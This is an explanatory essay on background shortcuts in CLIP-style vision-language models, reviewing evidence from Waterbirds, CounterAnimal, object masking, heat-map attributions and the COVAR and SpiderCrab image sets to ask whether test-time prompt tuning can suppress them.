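# Shortcuts in CLIP-style vision-language models, and whether test-time prompt tuning can suppress them

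## How CLIP classifies an image and what counts as a shortcut

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a vision model that OpenAI released in 2021. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with short texts, such as "a photo of a crab" and "a photo of a spider", and picking the text that matches best. Because the classes are written as text, anyone can change them without retraining the model. The term "CLIP-style models" covers CLIP and the many later models that share this design.

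CLIP compares the whole image with the text, so the background can affect the label. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a spider on a beach, which CLIP tends to label a crab. Its method keeps the model fixed and adjusts only the text prompt at test time, to try to stop the beach from affecting the label. To judge whether this can work, we need to know what CLIP computes. It uses one encoder for the image and another for the text of each candidate label, measures the similarity between the image and each text, and converts the similarities into probabilities with a softmax.

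### Training on images and captions

A CLIP-style model consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, neural networks that each turn their input into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so one can compare an image with a sentence directly. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both encoders together from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, without labelling the images with classes. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query.

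Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs (32,768 in the original) and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. This is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. Training pushes up the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and pushes down that of the $N^2-N$ mismatched ones. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, write the image-to-text half of the loss as

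$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i^{\top}y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i^{\top}y_j/\tau)}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the embeddings of the $i$-th image and its caption and $\tau$ is a positive number, the temperature. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true caption among all the captions in the batch. The other half of the loss is the mirror image: it picks the right image for each caption.

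This formula has no term for objects. The loss falls whenever a picture's embedding moves towards its own caption and away from the others, regardless of which pixels caused the move. If captions that mention gulls mostly come with pictures of the sea, then the sea is a good clue to the caption. Ranasinghe and colleagues compared the embedding at each position in a picture with the class texts, and found the label of the central object at every position, including the background. They conclude that such models easily conflate background and foreground.

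### Zero-shot classification

To classify with no training on the task (zero-shot), one writes a sentence for each of the $K$ classes, runs the sentences through the text encoder, and compares the results with the image. If $z_{\text{img}}$ is the image embedding and $z_k$ the text embedding of class $k$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(z_{\text{img}},z_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(z_{\text{img}},z_j)/\tau)}$$

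This is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The model's answer is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest similarity. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. It matched the original ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

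The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a small difference in similarity affects the class probabilities. It is learned during training, but Radford and colleagues capped the factor that multiplies the similarities, $1/\tau$, at 100, so $\tau$ can't go below 0.01.

Take that value, two classes, and some made-up similarities: 0.28 for the right class and 0.27 for the wrong one. Division by 0.01 gives 28 and 27, and the right class gets

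$$\frac{e^{28}}{e^{28}+e^{27}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}\approx 0.73.$$

If the same object appears in front of a background that adds 0.02 to the image's similarity with the wrong class, the scores become 28 and 29, and the probability of the right class drops to $1/(1+e)\approx 0.27$. CLIP now picks the wrong class, even though the object's contribution to the scores hasn't changed.

Only the difference between the classes matters here. A background that adds 0.02 to both leaves the probability at 0.73, and one that adds 0.02 to the right class raises it to 0.95. So a model that leans on the background gains by it as long as things appear where they usually do. (The temperature, for its part, has no say in which class wins. At $\tau=0.1$ the two probabilities would be 0.52 and 0.48, with the same answers as before and hardly any confidence. This will matter for methods that tune a prompt by looking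 at the model's confidence.)

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, do this bookkeeping in general. They write the image embedding as a sum of four parts: one for the object, one for the context, one for the combination of the two, and a remainder. The similarity with a class text splits in the same way. For an object in a scene where it rarely or never appeared during training they take the combination part to be small, and then the lead of the right class is roughly

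$$\delta\approx(\text{object's lead for the right class})-(\text{context's lead for the wrong class}).$$

In the example above, $\delta = 0.01-0.02=-0.01$, and a negative $\delta$ means a wrong answer. The split is always mathematically possible, but the simple subtraction depends on the assumption about the combination part. The formula is therefore best treated as a good approximation for unusual pairings and a worse one for familiar ones.

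### Why fine-grained tasks are fragile

In a fine-grained task, the classes resemble each other, such as species of bird or models of aircraft. The object alone then gives the right class only a small lead, so the background can change the answer. If the choice were instead between a spider and a bicycle, and the lead were 0.05 rather than 0.01, the right class would start with a probability of 0.993. The background that changed the answer in the earlier example would lower that only to 0.95.

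That requires both a small lead and a background that favours one class over the other. Two species of gull that live on the same coast may be nearly indistinguishable to the model, but the coast favours neither, so errors between them are more likely to be plain failures to tell gulls apart. The risk is greater for pairs of classes that look alike but usually appear in different places, such as spiders and crabs.

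Ma and colleagues attribute CLIP's weakness on fine-grained tasks to what they call decision shortcuts, but differences in training data may explain at least part of it. Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a classifier that they trained on each task, using features from ResNet-50. CLIP scored more than 20 points higher on Stanford Cars and Food101 (dishes), but more than 10 points lower on Flowers102 and FGVCAircraft, although all four tasks are fine-grained. They suspect that the differences come mainly from how many relevant examples each training set happened to contain. A low score on a fine-grained task therefore doesn't show that the background caused the errors, and testing that requires changing the background.

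### Shortcuts, spurious features and invariant features

The idea of a shortcut predates CLIP. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when they broke the link between shape and position. It had learned to classify by position and ignored shape. Since both rules fit every training example, nothing in the training data ruled out using position.

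Networks can take shortcuts on photographs too. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a network can often identify a cow by detecting grass, and Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach. They also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the share of patients with the disease differs between hospitals.

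A spurious feature is a property of the image, such as the grass or the token, that tends to appear with a class in the training data but does not define the class. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes it statistically as a feature that correlates strongly with the label, where the correlation may break down when the data change. An invariant feature, such as the shape of the animal, stays linked to the class when the surroundings change. For CLIP, a shortcut is a decision based on a spurious feature.

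A feature is spurious only relative to a task. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". For someone who wants to know which hospital made the scan, the metal token is the right thing to look at. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tests the same image encoder on bird classification, where the background is a distraction, and on scene recognition with the Places365 collection, where the background helps identify the scene. An encoder that discarded all backgrounds would avoid the shortcut on birds but lose the information it needs for scenes. This is a reason to leave the encoder as it is and look for a correction that the user can switch on for a particular task. The text prompt is a natural place for that correction because the user already states the task there.

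The original definition of a shortcut is a little awkward to apply to CLIP. Geirhos and colleagues compare performance on data like the training data with performance on data unlike it, but OpenAI has kept CLIP's 400 million training pairs private, so outsiders can't draw a fresh test set from the same source. They can instead hold the class fixed and vary the background, either by finding suitable photographs, as Wang and colleagues did for their CounterAnimal collection, or by creating the images.

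### Waterbirds and the worst group

The most widely used purpose-built test is Waterbirds, where the task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the test for ordinary supervised classifiers in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut each bird out of its original photograph and pasted it onto a photograph of either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest).

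A group is the set of images that share one class and one value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has two classes and two backgrounds, so it has four groups. In general, $K$ classes and $M$ backgrounds give $K\cdot M$ groups (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*). Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

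In the training set, 95% of the birds of each class are on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images, about 1.2%, show a waterbird on land. If the test images had the same mix, a classifier could get all the waterbirds on land wrong and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. For the test set, Sagawa and colleagues split the birds of each class equally between the two backgrounds, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. To compute the average, they weighted each group by its share of the training set. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in the usual way and got 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group.

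The weighting matters more than one might think. Here are the zero-shot accuracies, in per cent, of a CLIP model that Ranasinghe and colleagues trained themselves and tested on Waterbirds, with three possible answers instead of two:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 80.2 | 48.1 |
| Landbird | 38.8 | 71.7 |

The plain mean of the four numbers is 59.7%, but weighting them by the groups' approximate shares of the training set gives about 72%. Accuracy on the worst group is 38.8% either way. An average on Waterbirds therefore means little without the weights, and averages from different papers may not be comparable.

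For CLIP itself with the ViT-L/14 image encoder, Ma and colleagues report 83.71% accuracy on average and 32.87% in the worst group. (The average can't be a plain mean over the four groups, because perfect scores in the other three would give only 83.2%.) With the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, they report 67.67% and 40.04%. The larger model is therefore 16 points better on average but 7 points worse in its worst group, which someone comparing only the averages would miss.

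Worst-group accuracy also can't establish on its own that a model relies on the background. A model that answered "landbird" to every picture would score zero on waterbirds without using the background, so a low worst-group score can come from a general preference for one class. With two possible answers, 32.87% is well below the 50% expected from random guessing, which indicates a systematic bias toward the wrong answer but doesn't identify its source. The table with all four groups is more informative. Accuracy on waterbirds falls by 32.1 points when the background changes from water to land, and accuracy on landbirds falls by 32.9 points when it changes from land to water. The background causes both drops, which a fixed preference for one class could not do.

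Zero-shot CLIP is not trained on the Waterbirds training set, so any link it has between birds and backgrounds cannot come from the 95% of training images where the two match. The link comes from captions on the web. The class names may strengthen it, since "waterbird" and "landbird" each contain a word for a background, which probably makes Waterbirds a harsher test than most.

### What one can change without retraining

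Fine-tuning can make CLIP ignore backgrounds, but it usually requires labelled data and, as Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue, undermines the zero-shot ability that makes the model useful. If the weights stay frozen, we can still change four things.

The wording of the prompt is the simplest thing to change. Radford and colleagues gained almost 5 points on ImageNet by putting the class name into a sentence and averaging the embeddings of 80 such sentences. *SAGE* (2025), a method aimed at spurious features, also uses 80 templates and needs no training. One can also tune the prompt's vectors directly. The text encoder receives "a photo of a crab" as a row of vectors, some for the context words and some for the class name. Prompt tuning keeps the class name fixed and adjusts the context vectors by numerical optimisation, so the result need not correspond to any English phrase. A third option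 is to adjust the embeddings after the encoders have produced them. Peng and colleagues, for example, combine the object's part of an image embedding with other backgrounds. Finally, one can change the image itself by masking the background before encoding it.

Tuning the context vectors at test time requires an objective that doesn't depend on labels. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which Shu and colleagues introduced in 2022, tunes the vectors so that predictions on several altered copies of the test image agree and become confident. Spurious Feature Eraser (SEraser), the method of Ma and colleagues, tunes them so that predictions become uncertain on images that show suspected spurious features. Both methods change only the text side, and the same few context vectors serve every class. The image embedding stays the same and still encodes the beach. If the image encoder has lost the difference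 between a spider on sand and a crab on sand, changing the prompt can't recover it.

Ma and colleagues claim that CLIP already represents both the invariant features and the spurious ones, and fails because it uses the wrong ones. Their claim has two parts, and either could be false while the other is true. The first is that the image embedding contains enough information about the object to give the right answer in every group. The second is that a tuning objective that uses no labels can find a prompt that makes the model use that information.

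## Evidence from natural photographs

A model may fail on Waterbirds partly because the composite pictures in Waterbirds look odd. Wang and colleagues used CounterAnimal to test CLIP on ordinary photographs of wild animals. For each of 45 kinds of animal, the dataset has an easy group, with a background on which one particular CLIP model did well, and a hard group, with a background on which that model did badly. If accuracy drops from the easy group to the hard one, the background is the obvious explanation, but photographs of wild animals also differ in many other ways.

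### Building CounterAnimal

The photographs come from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife. Wang and colleagues searched it for animals that are also ImageNet classes and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each. They removed poor photographs by hand, including those where the animal was largely hidden or filled too little of the frame. They gave each remaining photograph one of 14 background labels, such as snow, grass or sky, and left out photographs that were hard to label.

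To choose the classes and groups, they used a single CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs. It had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet class names. If its accuracy on an animal varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds, they kept the animal. The photographs with the best background became its easy group and those with the worst became its hard group. This gave 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. Some of the gaps for the selecting model are very large:

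| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy (%) | Hard background | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice bear (polar bear) | Snow | 97.62 | Grass | 70.91 |
| Black swan | Water | 93.63 | Earth | 68.87 |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.70 | Sky | 55.45 |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.76 | Tree | 41.84 |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.92 | Hand | 17.02 |

If CLIP learned these links from its training data, the easy backgrounds should be more common there. Wang and colleagues checked this in LAION-5B, a much larger public collection, by counting the backgrounds among the 100 closest images for each animal. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list. For example, they found 17 ice bears on snow and 1 on grass, and 30 ostriches on the ground and none in water. The Arctic fox is an exception, with 23 on snow and 26 on grass, and some counts are too small to mean much (1 flamingo on water,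 none against the sky). On the whole, this supports their explanation, though nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the count for OpenAI's own training data.

### Larger models, more data and better-filtered data

Wang and colleagues found a drop in every CLIP model they tested at full scale, not only in the one used to select the photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 45 animals with equal weight for each. In the encoder names, the letter stands for the size of the network (B is the smallest here, then L, H, G and bigG), and the number is the width in pixels of the square patches into which the network divides the image.

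| Encoder | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.13 | 45.62 | 23.51 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.08 | 56.56 | 16.52 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.38 | 70.28 | 15.10 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18 | 53.18 | 20.00 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23 | 66.27 | 15.96 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57 | 76.96 | 10.61 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.36 | 64.24 | 16.12 |
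| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M (selected the photographs) | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 |

Larger models drop less, though not at every step. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop shrinks from 20.00 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.61 for ViT-bigG/14, but ViT-G/14 drops 13.49 points, more than the smaller ViT-H/14 at 12.61. Among OpenAI's models, the biggest improvement comes between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which differ in patch size but not in the size class of the network. Some of the apparent effect of scale may therefore come from processing the image in finer detail.

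Training on more data of the same kind reduced the drop only slightly. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, which is roughly five times larger, lowered it from 20.94 to 20.00 points for ViT-B/16 and from 17.59 to 15.96 for ViT-L/14. Better-filtered data helped more. ViT-L/14 drops only 9.39 points when trained on DataComp-1B, which is about half the size of LAION-2B but much more strictly filtered, and 10.22 points when trained on Data Filtering Networks (DFN), another filtered collection.

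These comparisons use the drop in percentage points, which can mislead when models differ in overall accuracy. A ViT-B/32 trained on a 14-million-pair subset of DataComp got 25.91% on the easy photographs and 11.65% on the hard ones. Its drop of 14.26 points is smaller than that of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 only because it had little accuracy to lose. The DataComp ViT-L/14 is more accurate than OpenAI's ViT-B/32, but it is no less sensitive to the change when measured by the relative increase in errors. It makes 1.9 times as many errors on the hard photographs as on the easy ones, compared with 1.8 times for OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

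The usual remedy is effective robustness. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), which compares 89 models on images ranked by how strongly they show spurious cues, defines it as

$$\text{acc}_{\text{hard}}-\beta(\text{acc}_{\text{easy}}),$$

where $\beta$ is a trend fitted across models that predicts hard accuracy from easy accuracy. A positive value means that the model does better on the hard images than its easy accuracy would suggest. When Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis with effective robustness, model size and data quality still helped notably more than the amount of data. That makes the ranking of the three fairly secure on CounterAnimal, but how much each of them helps depends on the measure.

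### Are ImageNet models more robust?

Wang and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, without captions. Their accuracy fell less on the hard groups than that of CLIP models with similar encoders. An ImageNet ViT-B/16 fell 9.99 points, from 84.97% to 74.98%, compared with 16.52 points for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. Wang and colleagues call this result surprising on the project's web page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* But a CLIP model's failures determined which photographs went into the hard groups, so CLIP models would be expected to do worse on them even if the two kinds of model were equally robust overall.

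This kind of selection can even produce gaps by chance. An average animal in CounterAnimal has about 159 easy and 132 hard photographs. If a model's true accuracy is 70% on both backgrounds, the measured difference has a standard error of about 5.4 points and exceeds the 5-point threshold about 35% of the time. Choosing the best and worst of several backgrounds makes that even more likely. Chance can't explain drops of 25 or 45 points, but some animals are probably in the collection only because of it. Wang and colleagues report that the drop reverses for some animals, such as the hyena and the beaver, when they test other CLIP models. They attribute this to overfitting to the model they used for selection.

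The model used for the selection also has the largest drop in their results, 6 to 7 points more than the ViT-B/32 models trained on LAION-2B and on OpenAI's data. Averaging over 80 prompt templates, instead of using only the one from the selection, reduced its drop from 30.18 to 23.46 points. They conclude that the selection mainly overfitted the prompt. They left both ViT-B/32 and LAION-400M out of their comparisons of model size and training data.

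Their answer to the objection is that they meant to select against CLIP. Earlier tests of robustness used images chosen with ImageNet models in mind, which made CLIP look good, and they wanted a test of the spurious features that CLIP learns. To show that the choice of model matters, they built a second collection, CounterAnimal-I, by the same procedure but with an ImageNet ResNet-50 as the selecting model. The drops on both collections, rounded to whole points, are:

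| Encoder and training | CounterAnimal (selected with CLIP) | CounterAnimal-I (selected with an ImageNet model) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, OpenAI CLIP | 23 | 18 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 15 | 28 |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI CLIP | 24 | 20 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 15 | 23 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI CLIP | 17 | 17 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 10 | 18 |

The order reverses: on CounterAnimal-I, the ImageNet models drop more than the CLIP models. So the claim that ImageNet models are more robust holds for backgrounds that trouble CLIP and fails for backgrounds that trouble ImageNet models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model learn different spurious features, which is a more modest claim and fits the numbers. The CLIP models do about as badly on both collections, so their drop on CounterAnimal can't be mainly a product of selecting against CLIP. (The two collections do share some pairs of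 backgrounds. Vultures, for instance, are easy against the sky and hard in trees in both.)

Other tests favour CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) measures how well a model separates true images of an ImageNet class from spurious distractors, and finds CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. The distractors include 50 known artefacts specific to the dataset, so the choice of images may influence this comparison as well. The paper also finds that larger CLIP models do better, which agrees with the CounterAnimal results.

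*Spuriosity Rankings* reports two results that help interpret the drop. First, fitting a linear classifier on ImageNet to a fixed CLIP image encoder significantly reduced effective robustness. The encoder hadn't changed, so the loss must come from how the classifier used its output. Second, per-class gaps are similar across models, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.69. This could be because the models learned the same shortcuts, or because images with unusual backgrounds are simply harder to recognise. Distinguishing these explanations requires looking at the animals without their backgrounds.

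### Isolating the animal

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, using OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks). A segmentation model divides the photograph into regions. For each region, OCCAM paints everything else grey, crops the picture to the region and enlarges the result to full size. CLIP then classifies the version that most probably shows the main object. If the background caused the whole drop on CounterAnimal, CLIP should now be about equally accurate on the easy and hard groups.

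For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the gap shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. It stayed at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, both stronger models. Across all the CLIP models from the original study, more than 5 points remained. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may simply be harder by about 8 to 10 points, and that the background contributes to the drop but may not be its main cause.

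In its main version, OCCAM picks the region to which CLIP gives the highest probability of matching the true label. For an ice bear, it could pick a patch of snow instead of the bear, which would help only in the easy group and so preserve the gap. Two checks make this unlikely to matter much. Rubinstein and colleagues also picked regions without the label, based on how confident several CLIP models were, and the gap was almost the same at 8.8 points. They also inspected 100 Waterbirds images and found that the label-based rule had picked something other than the bird in only 5.

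Waterbirds also shows that the masking works where the background is known to matter. There it raised OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 83.6% to 96.0% in the worst group, and masks of the actual birds gave 96.7%. (The starting figure of 83.6% is far above the 32.87% that Ma and colleagues report for the same encoder. Rubinstein and colleagues let CLIP choose among bird species and merged the answers into waterbirds and landbirds afterwards, which probably explains most of the difference.)

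The background may not account for all of the 6.5 points by which the gap shrank. Cropping and enlarging every animal to fill the frame also removes differences in how large the animals appear in the two groups. On the other hand, cut-out animals on grey are unfamiliar images, and if that hurts recognition more for animals in awkward poses, the remaining gap is too large. The result also depends on the masks, as the gap fell only to 12.7 points with a method whose masks fit less closely.

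With AlphaCLIP, the gap only narrowed from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but this is weaker evidence against the background as the cause of the gap than it looks. AlphaCLIP receives the whole photograph, together with a mask that marks where to look, so it may still use the background. Its lower score on Waterbirds, 89.1%, suggests that it does.

### Locating the evidence for a wrong label

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, left the photographs as they were and asked which part of each one led CLIP to its answer. Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), works in three steps. The image encoder computes an embedding for each patch, and CCI sorts the patches into $K$ clusters with similar embeddings, such as an animal's body or the water around it. It then blocks the encoder's attention to one cluster at a time, in every layer, so that those patches can't contribute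 to the image embedding. Finally it measures how much the similarity with the class text falls. If $s$ is the original similarity and $s_k$ the similarity without cluster $k$, the weight of that cluster is

$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}(s-s_j)}.$$

The weights form a heat map over the image. To check that the maps highlight the pixels that matter to CLIP's predictions, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels with noise, a few at a time, and tracked CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy fell faster than with any rival method they tried. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.181, against 0.246 for the next best method (lower is better).

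They then sorted the errors that a CLIP ViT-B/16 made on CounterAnimal. They used a segmentation model to separate foreground from background, and counted an error as background-driven if the heat map for the wrong label mainly overlapped the background. For the other errors, they gave GPT-4o the names of the true and predicted classes and asked whether the two look alike. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group were background-driven. Of all errors, 60.4% were confusions between similar classes, such as a jaguar that CLIP labelled a cheetah.

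Background-driven errors occur on 2.0% of all photographs in the easy group and 3.4% in the hard group. This 1.4-point difference is about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in error rates between the groups. If this is right, the background explains very little of the drop in accuracy.

However, CCI will tend to miss a background shortcut when the error is also a confusion between similar classes. It measures the evidence for the label that CLIP chose, but the choice depends on the difference between two labels, which is small in fine-grained tasks. Suppose a photograph of a jaguar on grass has a similarity of 0.29 with "cheetah" and 0.28 with "jaguar". Blocking the animal lowers the similarity with "cheetah" by 0.10, and blocking the grass lowers it by 0.02 but leaves "jaguar" unchanged. The animal gets five sixths of the weight, so this counts as a foreground error, as well as a confusion between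 similar classes. Yet without the grass, CLIP would have scored "cheetah" at 0.27 and picked "jaguar", so the error is also a background shortcut.

### COVAR

CounterAnimal has only two backgrounds per animal and no control over pose or distance. Agarwal and colleagues therefore built COVAR (Controlled Variants), a collection in which they changed one thing at a time. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes, including animals, vehicles and household objects, and had an image-editing model put each object in front of 20 backgrounds, from a beach to a living room, which produced 33,000 pictures. They then made 11 more versions of each picture: four with the object smaller in a wider scene, two from another viewpoint, two mirrored (one of them upside down), one shifted, one cropped and one rotated. The full set has 396,000 images.

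The average accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 was 23.78 points lower with new backgrounds than on the original photographs. The drop varied by class, from little or nothing for chimpanzees and warplanes to more than 50 points for slugs and water ouzels (birds that live by streams). Some of the errors are what a background shortcut would produce. CLIP labelled a spider on a beach as a crab, the same mistake that Ma and colleagues use as their example, and it often labelled pictures with railway tracks "locomotive" whatever the object was.

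Changing the background raised the share of background-driven errors from 6.7% on CounterAnimal to 15.6%. Since CLIP got 47.8% of the edited pictures wrong, such errors make up about 7.5% of all edited pictures. But accuracy fell by nearly 24 points, even though the edit was supposed to leave the object unchanged. For at least 16 of those points, therefore, CCI places the evidence for the wrong label on the object. Either the editing damaged the object, or the new background changed the answer without showing up in the heat map, as the grass did in the jaguar example. Agarwal and colleagues compare edited pictures with unedited ones, so their results don't separate the two explanations. In both cases, the 6.7% on CounterAnimal is better read as a minimum than as an estimate.

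The COVAR evaluation covered 18 CLIP-style models. The table shows eight of them, with their accuracy and the share of their errors driven by the background, both in per cent. "Small object" refers to the versions in which the object is smaller and the scene is wider.

| Encoder | Training data | Accuracy, new background | Share of errors | Accuracy, small object | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
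| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9 | 14.0 | 22.1 | 38.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2 | 15.6 | 25.0 | 33.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5 | 17.1 | 28.3 | 30.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7 | 16.9 | 30.1 | 35.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6 | 17.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 50.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2 | 15.7 | 32.6 | 30.2 |
| ViT-H/14 (378 pixels) | DFN-5B | 65.2 | 15.9 | 39.3 | 30.4 |

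The size of the object matters most. When the object shrinks, accuracy roughly halves for most models and the background-driven share of errors about doubles, as expected when the background fills more of the picture. A change of viewpoint lowers the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 almost as much, to 26.1%, but the background-driven share barely changes, at 16.8%. Those errors look like failures to recognise an object from an unusual angle. Mirroring the picture left to right or shifting it lowers accuracy only slightly, and cropping tends to help.

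The advantage of larger models is much less clear on COVAR than on CounterAnimal. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop on CounterAnimal is a third smaller for the ViT-bigG/14 than for the ViT-L/14, but on COVAR with new backgrounds, both models make background-driven errors on about 6.8% of all pictures. Agarwal and colleagues credit filtered data with lower reliance on the background, and the ViT-L/14 does have a slightly lower share of these errors when trained on DataComp than on LAION-2B. But the ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp has a far higher share than OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Larger models and better data raise accuracy on unusual backgrounds in both collections, but it is unclear whether they do so by reducing reliance on the background or by improving object recognition in general.

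### How much of the drop comes from the background

For OpenAI's models, a reasonable estimate is that backgrounds account for between about a tenth and somewhat over two fifths of the drop on CounterAnimal. The low figure comes from the heat maps, which probably miss many cases. The high figure comes from OCCAM, which removed 6.5 points of a 15.0-point drop for ViT-L/14 but also evened out the size of the animals. The two figures come from different encoders, and neither is a strict limit. For the strongest models that Rubinstein and colleagues tested, the background's share may be close to zero. A perfect correction for backgrounds should therefore not be expected to recover the full 23.51-point drop of OpenAI's ViT-B/32, or the full drop of any other model on CounterAnimal.

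Natural photographs can't narrow this down much further, because an animal's background varies with what it is doing. A flamingo on water is usually standing or wading, while a flamingo against the sky is flying, with its neck stretched out and its wings open. Agarwal and colleagues make the same point about flamingos. The sky is the hard background for flamingos, pelicans and black storks, but the easy one for vultures, which in a tree are perched and perhaps half hidden. More photographs of the same kind would only measure the combined effect of pose and background more precisely.

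We also can't tell from the accuracies whether CLIP's image embedding still contains the information needed to identify the animal, which is the first part of Ma and colleagues' claim. In Wang and colleagues' results, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 ranks the right class first for 70.28% of the hard photographs and among its top five, out of 1,000, for 93.19%. So in about three quarters of its errors on hard photographs, it ranks the right class second to fifth. This is encouraging, because a small change to the scores might correct many of those errors. But we would also expect a high rank if the embedding recorded that the animal is some kind of big cat and had lost the details that separate a jaguar from a cheetah.

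## Does CLIP already hold the right features? Evidence from altered images and embeddings

If CLIP can recognise a spider but labels it "crab" because of the beach in the picture, removing the beach should correct the label. Researchers have tried this by masking the background before encoding the picture and by removing the background's contribution from the embedding. The second method tests Ma and colleagues' claim more closely, because a tuned prompt is compared with the embedding of the whole picture, including the beach.

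### How Ma and colleagues built SpiderCrab and CamelDeer

Ma and colleagues considered the usual robustness benchmarks unsuitable for CLIP. The shortcuts in those benchmarks mostly come from specially composed training sets that were not used to train CLIP, and CLIP's web training data may include the test images. The researchers therefore generated new images with a procedure they call S2E ("shortcut-to-evaluate").

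They start with animals that CLIP has trouble telling apart, such as camels and deer, and swap the habitats people associate with them, putting camels in grassland and deer in desert. They prompt image generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney with these scenes and discard any pictures that don't meet their criteria, for instance because the animal is missing. This process produces two sets of images, CamelDeer and SpiderCrab. The hardest group in SpiderCrab is spiders on beaches.

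To test whether CLIP knows the animals, they used Segment Anything (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation model, to find the foreground and mask everything else. CLIP then classified the masked pictures, with no tuning. Worst-group accuracy is in per cent:

| Test set | Image encoder | Original | Masked | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiderCrab | ViT-B/32 | 42.00 | 90.40 | 83 |
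| CamelDeer | ViT-B/32 | 66.40 | 87.20 | 62 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | 40.04 | 51.53 | 19 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 32.87 | 40.81 | 12 |

The SpiderCrab result is the main evidence Ma and colleagues offer for their premise. CLIP misclassified most of the spiders on beaches but classified nearly all of them correctly once the beach was removed from the images.

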